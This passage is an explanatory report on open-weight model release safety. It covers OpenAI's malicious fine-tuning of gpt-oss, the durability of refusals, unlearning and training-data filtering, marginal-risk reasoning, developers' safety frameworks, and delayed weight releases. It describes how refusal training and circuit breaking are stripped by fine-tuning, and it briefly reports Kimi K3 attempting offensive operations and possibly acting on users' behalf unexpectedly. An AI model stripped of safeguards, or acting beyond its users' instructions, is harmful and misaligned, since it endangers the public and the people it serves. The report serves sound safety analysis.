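OpenAI altered a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b in two ways. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to train the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests. OpenAI then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. It published only an outline of these methods and did not release the altered models.

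OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "High" level of capability for each kind of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. They used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 with clever prompts.

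No laboratory can safely test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, so most of the biology tests use harmless tasks that resemble the hard steps. OpenAI ran four of its own and compared the results with those of three open models:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
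| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | No clear difference from R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Clearly better than the rivals |

The extra training in biology improved many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data to address that weakness. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on everything else. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well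 as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a web browser.

These results are less reassuring than they would have been a few months earlier. OpenAI had just treated another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology, so o3 was no longer its most capable model.

OpenAI's comparison with open rivals was uneven because it maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It used prompts to get around those models' refusals but otherwise tested them as published. An attacker could train those models too, so the gap between them and the altered gpt-oss probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss as released, without a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had an interest in concluding that gpt-oss added little, but the uneven fine-tuning fairly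 clearly biases the comparison the other way. A model that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune can also add risk even if it scores no higher, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't measure this.

### The cyber results

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. It trained the model on 264 of them and kept a separate, professional-level set for the final test. It also built five simulated networks where the model had to chain several steps. The model had web access, so OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions.

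Scores on the professional exercises rose only slightly after the training, and the increase could be due to chance. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The two changes that had helped most in biology did little to improve performance on the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so OpenAI had no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in this sort of general work, and more hacking practice did not fix these problems.

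OpenAI also tried other ways of getting more out of the model, such as having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. However, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 tries at each. A well-equipped attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching published code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

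### What the gpt-oss test leaves uncertain

The "worst case" in the study's title is the worst that OpenAI managed to produce, and a real attacker might produce something worse. OpenAI used a fairly small set of training data, which included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. It gave the model simple tools, although other researchers have improved results by dividing a task among several AI agents. OpenAI had also removed some documents on hazardous biology from the model's original training text, and it didn't try putting them back. The scores were imprecise too, with margins of error of several percentage points on some tests.

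METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's study, which contained preliminary results. It examined how OpenAI tested whether malicious fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review wasn't an endorsement of the release.

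The cyber results are also out of date as a guide to what open models can do. Within a year, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A developer can't assume that malicious fine-tuning will add as little to a newer model as it added to gpt-oss. If a lack of general skill held gpt-oss back, the same training in hacking might help a model more if it manages its time and tools well.

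No comparable test of a 2026 open-weight release is publicly known. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues found that, of ten widely downloaded model families, only gpt-oss had documentation that reported a tampering test. Other developers may test without publishing anything. Nvidia's model card for Kimi K3, for example, lists the details of the testing data as undisclosed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, treats dangerous-capability evaluations under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release, and full access to the weights as necessary for auditors.

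Even if every developer ran such a test, the results would be hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that the outcome can depend heavily on small choices in how the tester fine-tunes the model, and that researchers have no agreed measure of an attack's strength. Some count training steps, while others measure computing or effort. Safeguards that hold up against one kind of tampering may fail against another, so a developer could choose a test that its safeguards happen to pass.

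### Refusals, unlearning and guard models

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of the knowledge needed to answer it in the weights. This is why gpt-oss lost little ability when OpenAI removed its refusals.

Unlearning goes further by using an algorithm, after training, to suppress what a model has learned about a particular subject. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when a prompt concerns a harmful topic and is meant to keep it normal otherwise. Researchers measure the durability of such methods in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. A method's inventors often report that it survives thousands of fine-tuning examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, it usually fails within dozens of steps when other researchers attack it, and lasts several hundred at best. Methods that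 last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

Fine-tuning can also remove the protection of circuit breaking by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned protected models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, and the protection rapidly stopped working. This is a serious weakness in a model that customers are meant to adapt.

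Guard models are separate filters, and anyone running a model at home can leave them off. Mistral released one called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims it performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia also offer guard models with their open-weight releases. A hosting company or a hospital can use one to block harmful requests from its own users.

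### Filtering the training data

A more durable option is to keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch that differed only in how their training data was filtered. The models had the same design and learned from the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens, so the researchers could attribute differences in the results to the filtering.

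The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list of biological vocabulary, such as "pathogen". More than 91% of the documents in the main training set contain too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples mixed with ordinary text checks the remaining documents and discards those likely to contain hazardous knowledge. This stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

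For their most strictly filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues used the word search alone and discarded every document it flagged. This removed 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of the material used in the last phase of training. For a second version, they used the small language model to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged in the last phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

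O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Random guessing among the four options scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology were not visibly lower.

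The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text defeated circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

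This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who could do that could easily run them for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing time. The harmless questions and texts they borrowed had cost their creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But they don't know how much of it an attacker would need.

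A larger weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and placed the relevant paper's summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, even though they lacked the knowledge without it. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting a model to a search engine.

It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. But a novice may not know what to search for or which paper to trust. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and suggest that models may also search better in fields they know. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with access to the whole internet. They know of no direct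 test of this in large models.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using the text in the prompt, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data to teach the model wrong answers. This had no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

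### Why OpenAI's filtering seemed to fail

OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, removing some hazardous text and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs similarly on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology, so the filtering may have had little effect.

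The two studies don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI left about half of the material in those datasets, and a model may still learn a fact that appears in fewer training documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, even if that meant losing harmless ones. Their comparison also isolates the effect of filtering better, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models and may perform differently in biology for other reasons.

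On the other hand, OpenAI tested a model that people use. The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters (weights), can't hold a conversation, and do worse than other open models of their size. Larger models may learn the same fact from fewer documents, in which case a filter that misses a few would protect them less well. Developers would need to repeat the experiment at a commercial scale to find out.

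### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, such as how a particular virus behaves. A model can't easily infer these facts from history books or computer code, and most customers will never ask about them. Filtering is less suited to toxic language, which a model can produce without specialist knowledge. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it, but does not need exposure to a dangerous fact.

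Even in science, the filter may have to be broad. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing a whole field of science or engineering is a more durable safeguard than removing one narrow topic. A developer that wants this protection must therefore remove some useful knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge.

Hacking is much harder to separate from legitimate work. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to find it and understand how someone could exploit it. Hacking also relies on general skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and using a command line, that make a model useful for ordinary programming. A filter could remove tutorials on breaking into networks, but a capable model might work out much of their content from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

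The gpt-oss results support the same conclusion. General faults, such as poor use of time and tools, held the model back in the hacking tests. Every developer of programming agents is trying to fix these faults, so its models will probably get better at hacking even if it never trains them to hack.

Kimi K3 may be a partial exception, since it did well on general tests but poorly on cyber exploits. The Decoder suggests an explanation based on an American official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on an Anthropic model's outputs. Those outputs would contain few examples of hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with it. If this is right, leaving hacking out of the later stages of training can weaken a model's offensive skills without ruining its programming ability. But this hypothesis rests on an allegation, and Moonshot may simply have put less work into security.

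### What protection costs a competitor

Filtering biology out of the training data should lose a developer few sales. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, it added less than 1% to the computing bill, and they found no loss of performance in other subjects. Some biologists would get a worse model, but they could partly make up for this by giving it the papers they want to discuss. An attacker could also supply missing information this way.

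The bigger risk is that a developer has to design the filter before the most expensive part of training, and may discover only at the end that it removed too much or too little. Correcting the mistake could mean training the model again, a long delay in a market where models are outdated within months. Filtering is also harder in practice than in the experiment, because commercial models learn from many languages and often from images.

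Removing material would hurt a developer much more in cybersecurity. Programming is one of the main reasons people pay for AI, and a developer that removed enough material to make its model bad at hacking would probably make it worse at programming too. Its customers could switch to another open model the same day. Guard models avoid this problem because they leave the main model unchanged, but that also means they don't restrain anyone who has the weights.

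Tampering tests are expensive, although they don't make the product worse. To imitate an attacker with a seven-figure budget, a developer needs many of that attacker's resources. Even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival model for comparison. The expense would be harder to bear for companies with few chips to spare, including many in China. New rival models can also make a comparison out of date before the study is finished. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, two of the three open models that OpenAI used elsewhere in the study, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so SecureBio's comparison left them out.

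Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, because the work is risky and attackers can eventually defeat any safeguard.

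## Judging a release against what rivals have already published

A tampering test can show how much a model might help an attacker, but not how much of that help the attacker could already get from models that other companies have published. To find out, a developer has to estimate the marginal risk of its release, which is the expected harm if it releases the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't.

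Expected harm depends on how many people attempt something harmful, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success causes. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a certain cyberattack with existing models, and 10% succeed. A new model that raises the success rate to 12% would add two successful attacks a year. So would a model that leaves the rate at 10% but is so cheap to run that 20 more groups try. A comparison of test scores would not account for those extra groups.

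Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out this approach when Llama 2 was still one of the main open models. They asked how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

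1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist without open models.
4. Gather evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought this risk was low in some cases, such as using AI to find software flaws, but expected that to change as models and defences improved. Open models have become much better at hacking since then, so a developer can't rely on the 2024 judgement to justify a release today.

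The method also sets out steps but no exact criteria for assessing the risk, as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out. Two developers could therefore follow all six steps and disagree about whether to publish the same model.

### The choice of baseline

Much of the disagreement can come from what each developer assumes attackers already have. Suppose a new open model would give a novice a 12% chance of success at some harmful task. With these illustrative numbers, its marginal risk could be large or zero:

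| What the novice would otherwise use | Chance of success without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 3% | 9 points |
| A closed model on a filtered service | 6% | 6 points |
| The best published open model | 10% | 2 points |
| An open model expected next month | 12% | 0 points |

A closed model may be more capable than any open one, but an attacker gets only the help that gets past its filters before the operator closes the account. A developer that uses the closed model's full ability as its baseline will therefore make its own release look safer than it is. OpenAI may have done this when it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused. The operator of a closed model can also tighten its filters later, which would lower the baseline after the new weights were public.

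The best published open model is a more stable comparison, because nobody can recall it.

Models that rivals are expected to publish soon are harder to account for. If a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model in four months, a release now adds harm only for those four months. A release that would otherwise lead to two extra attacks a year then adds about 0.7 in total. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival publishes in four months, and a 50% chance that it publishes nothing that year, the release adds an expected 1.3 or so attacks over the year.

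Forecasts that a rival will publish can also be self-fulfilling. If two companies each expect the other to publish, both can judge the marginal risk of their own release to be zero, and then publish models that neither would have released alone. Rivals can change their plans, too. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work, and Alibaba has kept its largest models private. A developer that counted on either release would have overestimated the capabilities attackers were about to gain.

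Zhang, drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, notes that marginal-risk results are hard to interpret without a shared baseline, which developers often struggle to establish.

### The argument that the capability is already available

A developer may argue that a rival's weights are already available, so its own add little. This conclusion needs several premises:

1. The rival's model would help an attacker at least as much as the new one.
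2. Anyone who could run the new model can also run the rival's.
3. Attackers would be just as willing to use the rival's model.
4. An attacker would gain nothing from having both.
5. The rival's model will remain easy to get.

A developer has to compare two models on the harmful task itself to show that they are equally capable. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyber exploits, so a rival that matched its overall score might be much more useful to a hacker. The tester should also alter both models, not just the new one.

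Even a fair test may be too imprecise to detect a real difference between two models. A tester would need about 3,800 independent attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 12% success rate from a 10% one at the usual 5% significance level. After a few hundred attempts, a developer could honestly report no significant difference, even though a fifth more attacks would succeed with its model.

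Two equally capable models may differ greatly in how easy they are to run. Few individuals could run Kimi K3 on their own hardware. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A model that matched K3's abilities but ran on one processor would give many more people private access to those abilities. Kapoor and colleagues also mention that the need for expertise can remain a barrier after the weights are public, so better instructions and simpler software could add risk too.

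An attacker with little money can instead rent access to K3 from a hosting company, but Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor or moderate customers' use of a model. For an attacker who wants to avoid being watched, a large model available from many hosts is a poor substitute for a small one that runs on a private computer.

Trust probably matters more to legitimate users than to criminals, who have less reason to care where a model comes from unless they suspect that it contains a backdoor. US agencies that block DeepSeek could use an equally capable American model. This would increase the benefits of the release, but also the number of important systems exposed to any flaw in the model.

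An attacker can also try two models on the same task. If each succeeds 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If both fail on exactly the same tasks, the chance stays at 10%. Models learn from much of the same text, so their failures probably overlap a lot. Still, a new model that is no better than its rival could raise the attacker's chance of success by several percentage points, and testing each model separately wouldn't reveal this.

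The rival's model may not stay as easy to get. Kapoor and colleagues point out that its developer can work with download sites to stop distributing new copies. That would deter some casual users, but they could switch to another company's model if an equally capable one had been published in the meantime.

These premises are most plausible for a model that is clearly weaker than one already published and no easier to run. Amazon's Ergo might be such a model, since Raschka ranks it behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only if it is also weaker at hacking and biology. Moonshot could not have made the same argument for K3.1 Pro if it was the most capable open model at those tasks, because no published model would have matched it.

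### How small additions accumulate

Suppose developers agree that a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success with the best published model. That chance starts at 10%, and five companies each publish a model that just meets the rule:

| Release | Chance of success | Added to the best published model | Added to the original 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
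| First | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

The chance of success has doubled from 10% to 20%, so 100 attempts a year now produce 20 successful attacks instead of 10. Yet every company followed the rule, and none added more than 2 points. If the rule had compared each release with the original 10%, it would have stopped the second release, which brought the total increase to 4 points.

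The five companies correctly measured that each release added only 2 points, given the ones before it. Their mistake was to let every release raise the baseline for the next. Competition makes this more likely because each company wants to beat the best open model on the market, and a better model is often better at hacking too.

A fixed baseline has a drawback too. Suppose a company that ignores the rule publishes a model with a 20% success rate. A developer that keeps to the 10% baseline still can't publish a model with a 13% rate, although most attackers would have little use for it. Withholding it would protect few people and deprive legitimate users of a model they might prefer. In this case, the developer is right to cite the rival's model as a reason to release its own.

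One solution is to allow an exception for models that add nothing to what attackers can already do. Companies following this rule could never raise attackers' success rate. But since tests can't reliably distinguish 12% from 10%, a developer would need to show that its model was clearly worse than the published one at the harmful task, and no easier to run. It would also need to test whether the two models together were more useful to attackers than either alone.

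### Ceilings on dangerous capability

A fixed baseline of 10% with an allowance of 2 points amounts to a ceiling of 12%. Developers could instead set the ceiling directly, according to how much harm they think society should accept. They might allow a 12% success rate for a fraud that costs its victims a few thousand dollars, but not for an attack that could kill thousands. They also wouldn't have to accept existing risk just because somebody has already created it. If 10% is too high, they could set the ceiling at 5%.

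To apply a ceiling, a developer has to know whether a model is above or below it. Zhang reports that even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer in that position could cautiously assume that the model is over the ceiling, but competitors that interpret the same evidence more generously would publish first.

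The ceiling also has to apply to those competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that under their proposal, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind. It says it paused work on its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

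OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits. It wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Such a general measure would also be a poor guide to specific kinds of misuse, because two models can predict ordinary text equally well but differ greatly in their knowledge of biological weapons.

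### Counting benefits from the same baseline

Defenders use open models too, so a release that adds some risk may still reduce harm overall. But if a developer counts only the risk its model adds beyond existing models, it has to count only the added benefits as well.

Suppose defenders could prevent 30 attacks a year with a new model and 28 with the best model already published. The new model would also help attackers succeed two more times a year. Releasing it would therefore prevent two more attacks and cause two more, so if the attacks are equally serious, the benefits and harms cancel out. A developer that compares all 30 prevented attacks with the 2 additional ones will wrongly conclude that the release is very good for security. A critic could make the opposite mistake by counting every attack that uses the new model as additional harm, while crediting it only with the two extra attacks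 it prevents.

Hugging Face's defence against the July break-in is good evidence that open models can help defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing another model of similar ability, because Hugging Face already had GLM-5.2. Another release would have helped it only if the new model was better at the work, cheaper to run or easier to run.

Benefits accumulate over a series of releases just as risks do. If regulators compare five releases with the original 10% baseline, they should also count how much those models have helped defenders since then. By the fifth release, defenders may also have fixed enough flaws that a model which once gave attackers a 20% chance of success now gives them 15%. At least in hacking, testers would need to rerun old models against current defences to check whether this has happened.

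It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Zhang observes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders must guard every route and may not trust unreliable AI tools in their most important systems. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term. In Commey's baseline case, however, defenders have the advantage over sophisticated adversaries.

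### What safety frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. To decide whether a model reaches High capability in biology or chemistry, OpenAI compares the help the model gives novices with the help they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot raise that baseline. But when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether such a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold.

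A separate clause applies if a rival releases a High-capability model, or one at the more dangerous Critical level, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI rigorously confirms this, it may change its own requirements, as long as the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025.

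OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement is a weak limit if the rival is careless enough. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 41% and still be more protective. If the rival has published its weights, users can remove its safeguards, so almost any filter on a hosted service would be more protective. The limit on overall risk therefore has to be the main constraint, but OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase. If 2 points isn't meaningful, the clause could permit the same gradual rise as the five releases.

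The clause doesn't distinguish hosted services from published weights, but it gives OpenAI more room to loosen safeguards on a hosted service, because OpenAI can point to monitoring and vetted access as protections that the rival lacks. To make the same case for published weights, it would need safeguards that survive tampering better than the rival's. The framework also lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new review of an existing model, and it calls for tests that include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans such a release.

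The clause may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic keeps its model weights private, so its rules mainly concern hosted models and protecting the weights from theft. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has dealt with rivals. The original version, from September 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor threatening imminent global catastrophe through reckless development. The second version allowed it to do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent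 protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It argued that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less responsible ones. It still promises some protections whatever its rivals do, including filters, access controls and security for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. It now presents stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, as recommendations for the whole industry. A state that stole the weights would have much the same freedom to use them as if they had been openly released.

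Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and will add protections if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable, so competition could push its standards up as well as down.

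If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Williams and Freund think the old arrangement would have given Anthropic a reason to understate its marginal risk, since a low estimate would have let it proceed without abandoning its promise to pause. Some of that temptation remains under the new policy because Anthropic still writes the assessment itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the company's honesty but concludes that it has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable.

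Anthropic (2023) has updated the policy three times since the rewrite, most recently in May 2026. Its published summaries of those updates list no change to the provisions on rivals. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside review of risk reports.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape the criteria in its own framework for deciding which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Özcan and colleagues found that when Meta published its most advanced open models in 2025, it released no assessment of them against its own framework, and Meta had not promised to in the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what baseline Meta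 had used, or whether it had compared its models with a rival's at all.

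## Decisions to delay, limit or withhold weights

A developer that isn't ready to publish a model's weights has several options short of keeping them private for good:

| Option | What the public gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access first | The hosted service now, the weights on a set date | Control for a few days or weeks |
| Delayed weights | The weights once the developer finishes further work | The chance to change or cancel the release |
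| A smaller open version | The weights of a weaker model | Its best model |
| Reduced capabilities | The weights of a model made worse at certain tasks | A more capable version, if it has one |
| A restricted licence | The weights, with conditions on their use | A legal claim against anyone who breaks the conditions |
| No weights | The hosted service only | Full control |

In a staged release, a developer combines these options and widens access gradually. It might start with a few security companies, then add paying customers and publish the weights last, looking for problems at each step. Özcan and colleagues recommend a version in which a developer opens a model further only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. The developer therefore has to be willing to stop, and if it has already announced a release date for the weights, it has little time to act on what it learns.

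A delay makes a release safer only if someone uses the time, for example if the developer fixes a fault in the model or programmers repair the software flaws it can find. But a delay also makes the developer the model's only seller for a while, and a warning that the model is dangerously good at hacking is good advertising. The timing of each decision helps test the developer's stated reason for it.

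### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not be released that month because researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025), but he didn't mention safety.

A month later, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman postponed it again and gave no new date. This time he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as adding that weights "can't be pulled back" and that this was new for the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated."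 OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August, about three weeks late. It was the company's first open model since GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025).

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in the same week that OpenAI delayed its model for the second time. Vector Engineering Lab, a weekly digest, mentions speculation that K2 caused the delay, but cites nobody. This is plausible, because OpenAI would have been embarrassed to launch a model that was worse than one a little-known Chinese company had just released.

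The safety explanation has better evidence. OpenAI's study of malicious fine-tuning compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, so OpenAI must have run those tests between K2's release and 5 August, almost exactly the period of the delay. It could also have been improving the model during that time. Protecting revenue better explains which model OpenAI gave away than when it did so, since gpt-oss was about a generation behind GPT-5, which went on sale two days later.

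### Moonshot's eleven days

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot explained that it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to "align technical details", and it gave no safety reason for the delay.

The engineering explanation is convincing because K3's unusual design interferes with how hosts normally save and reuse a model's earlier calculations, so Moonshot had to write new code for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of its software for running K3, according to The Decoder (2026). Seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter that day, most at Moonshot's own prices (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

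The other explanations for the timing are weaker. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity, but only after it had set the date, and the shortage was a reason to publish sooner. Being the only seller for eleven days could have brought in extra revenue, but Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions on the third day. In the week before the weights came out, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and the White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, according to GZERO Media. Moonshot denied the accusation and published on schedule. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source on 17 July, The Wire China (2026) reports, but Moonshot had promised the weights the day before.

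UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights, though Moonshot hadn't made publication depend on the results. In the launch post, Moonshot also warned that K3 may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" and advised users to give it stricter instructions. It published the weights without waiting to fix this problem.

### Z.ai's security review

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Until then, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of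 no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai offered its previous model, GLM-5.2, to paying subscribers on 13 June, according to Dataconomy, and released its weights on 16 June, according to CAISI. With GLM-5.3, the gap grew to about two weeks. Moonshot's engineering reason doesn't explain the longer gap, because GLM-5.3 has the same underlying design as GLM-5.2 and hosts would have needed little new software to run it. Nor does the Chinese government's proposal to restrict exports of hacking tools, which came two months later. The delay did give Z.ai a longer period of exclusive sales and a lot of publicity, but safety is the best explanation for the extra time.

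What Z.ai achieved in those two weeks is less clear. The company's own scores put GLM-5.3 well ahead of the open competition at exploiting flaws, but only slightly ahead at finding them:

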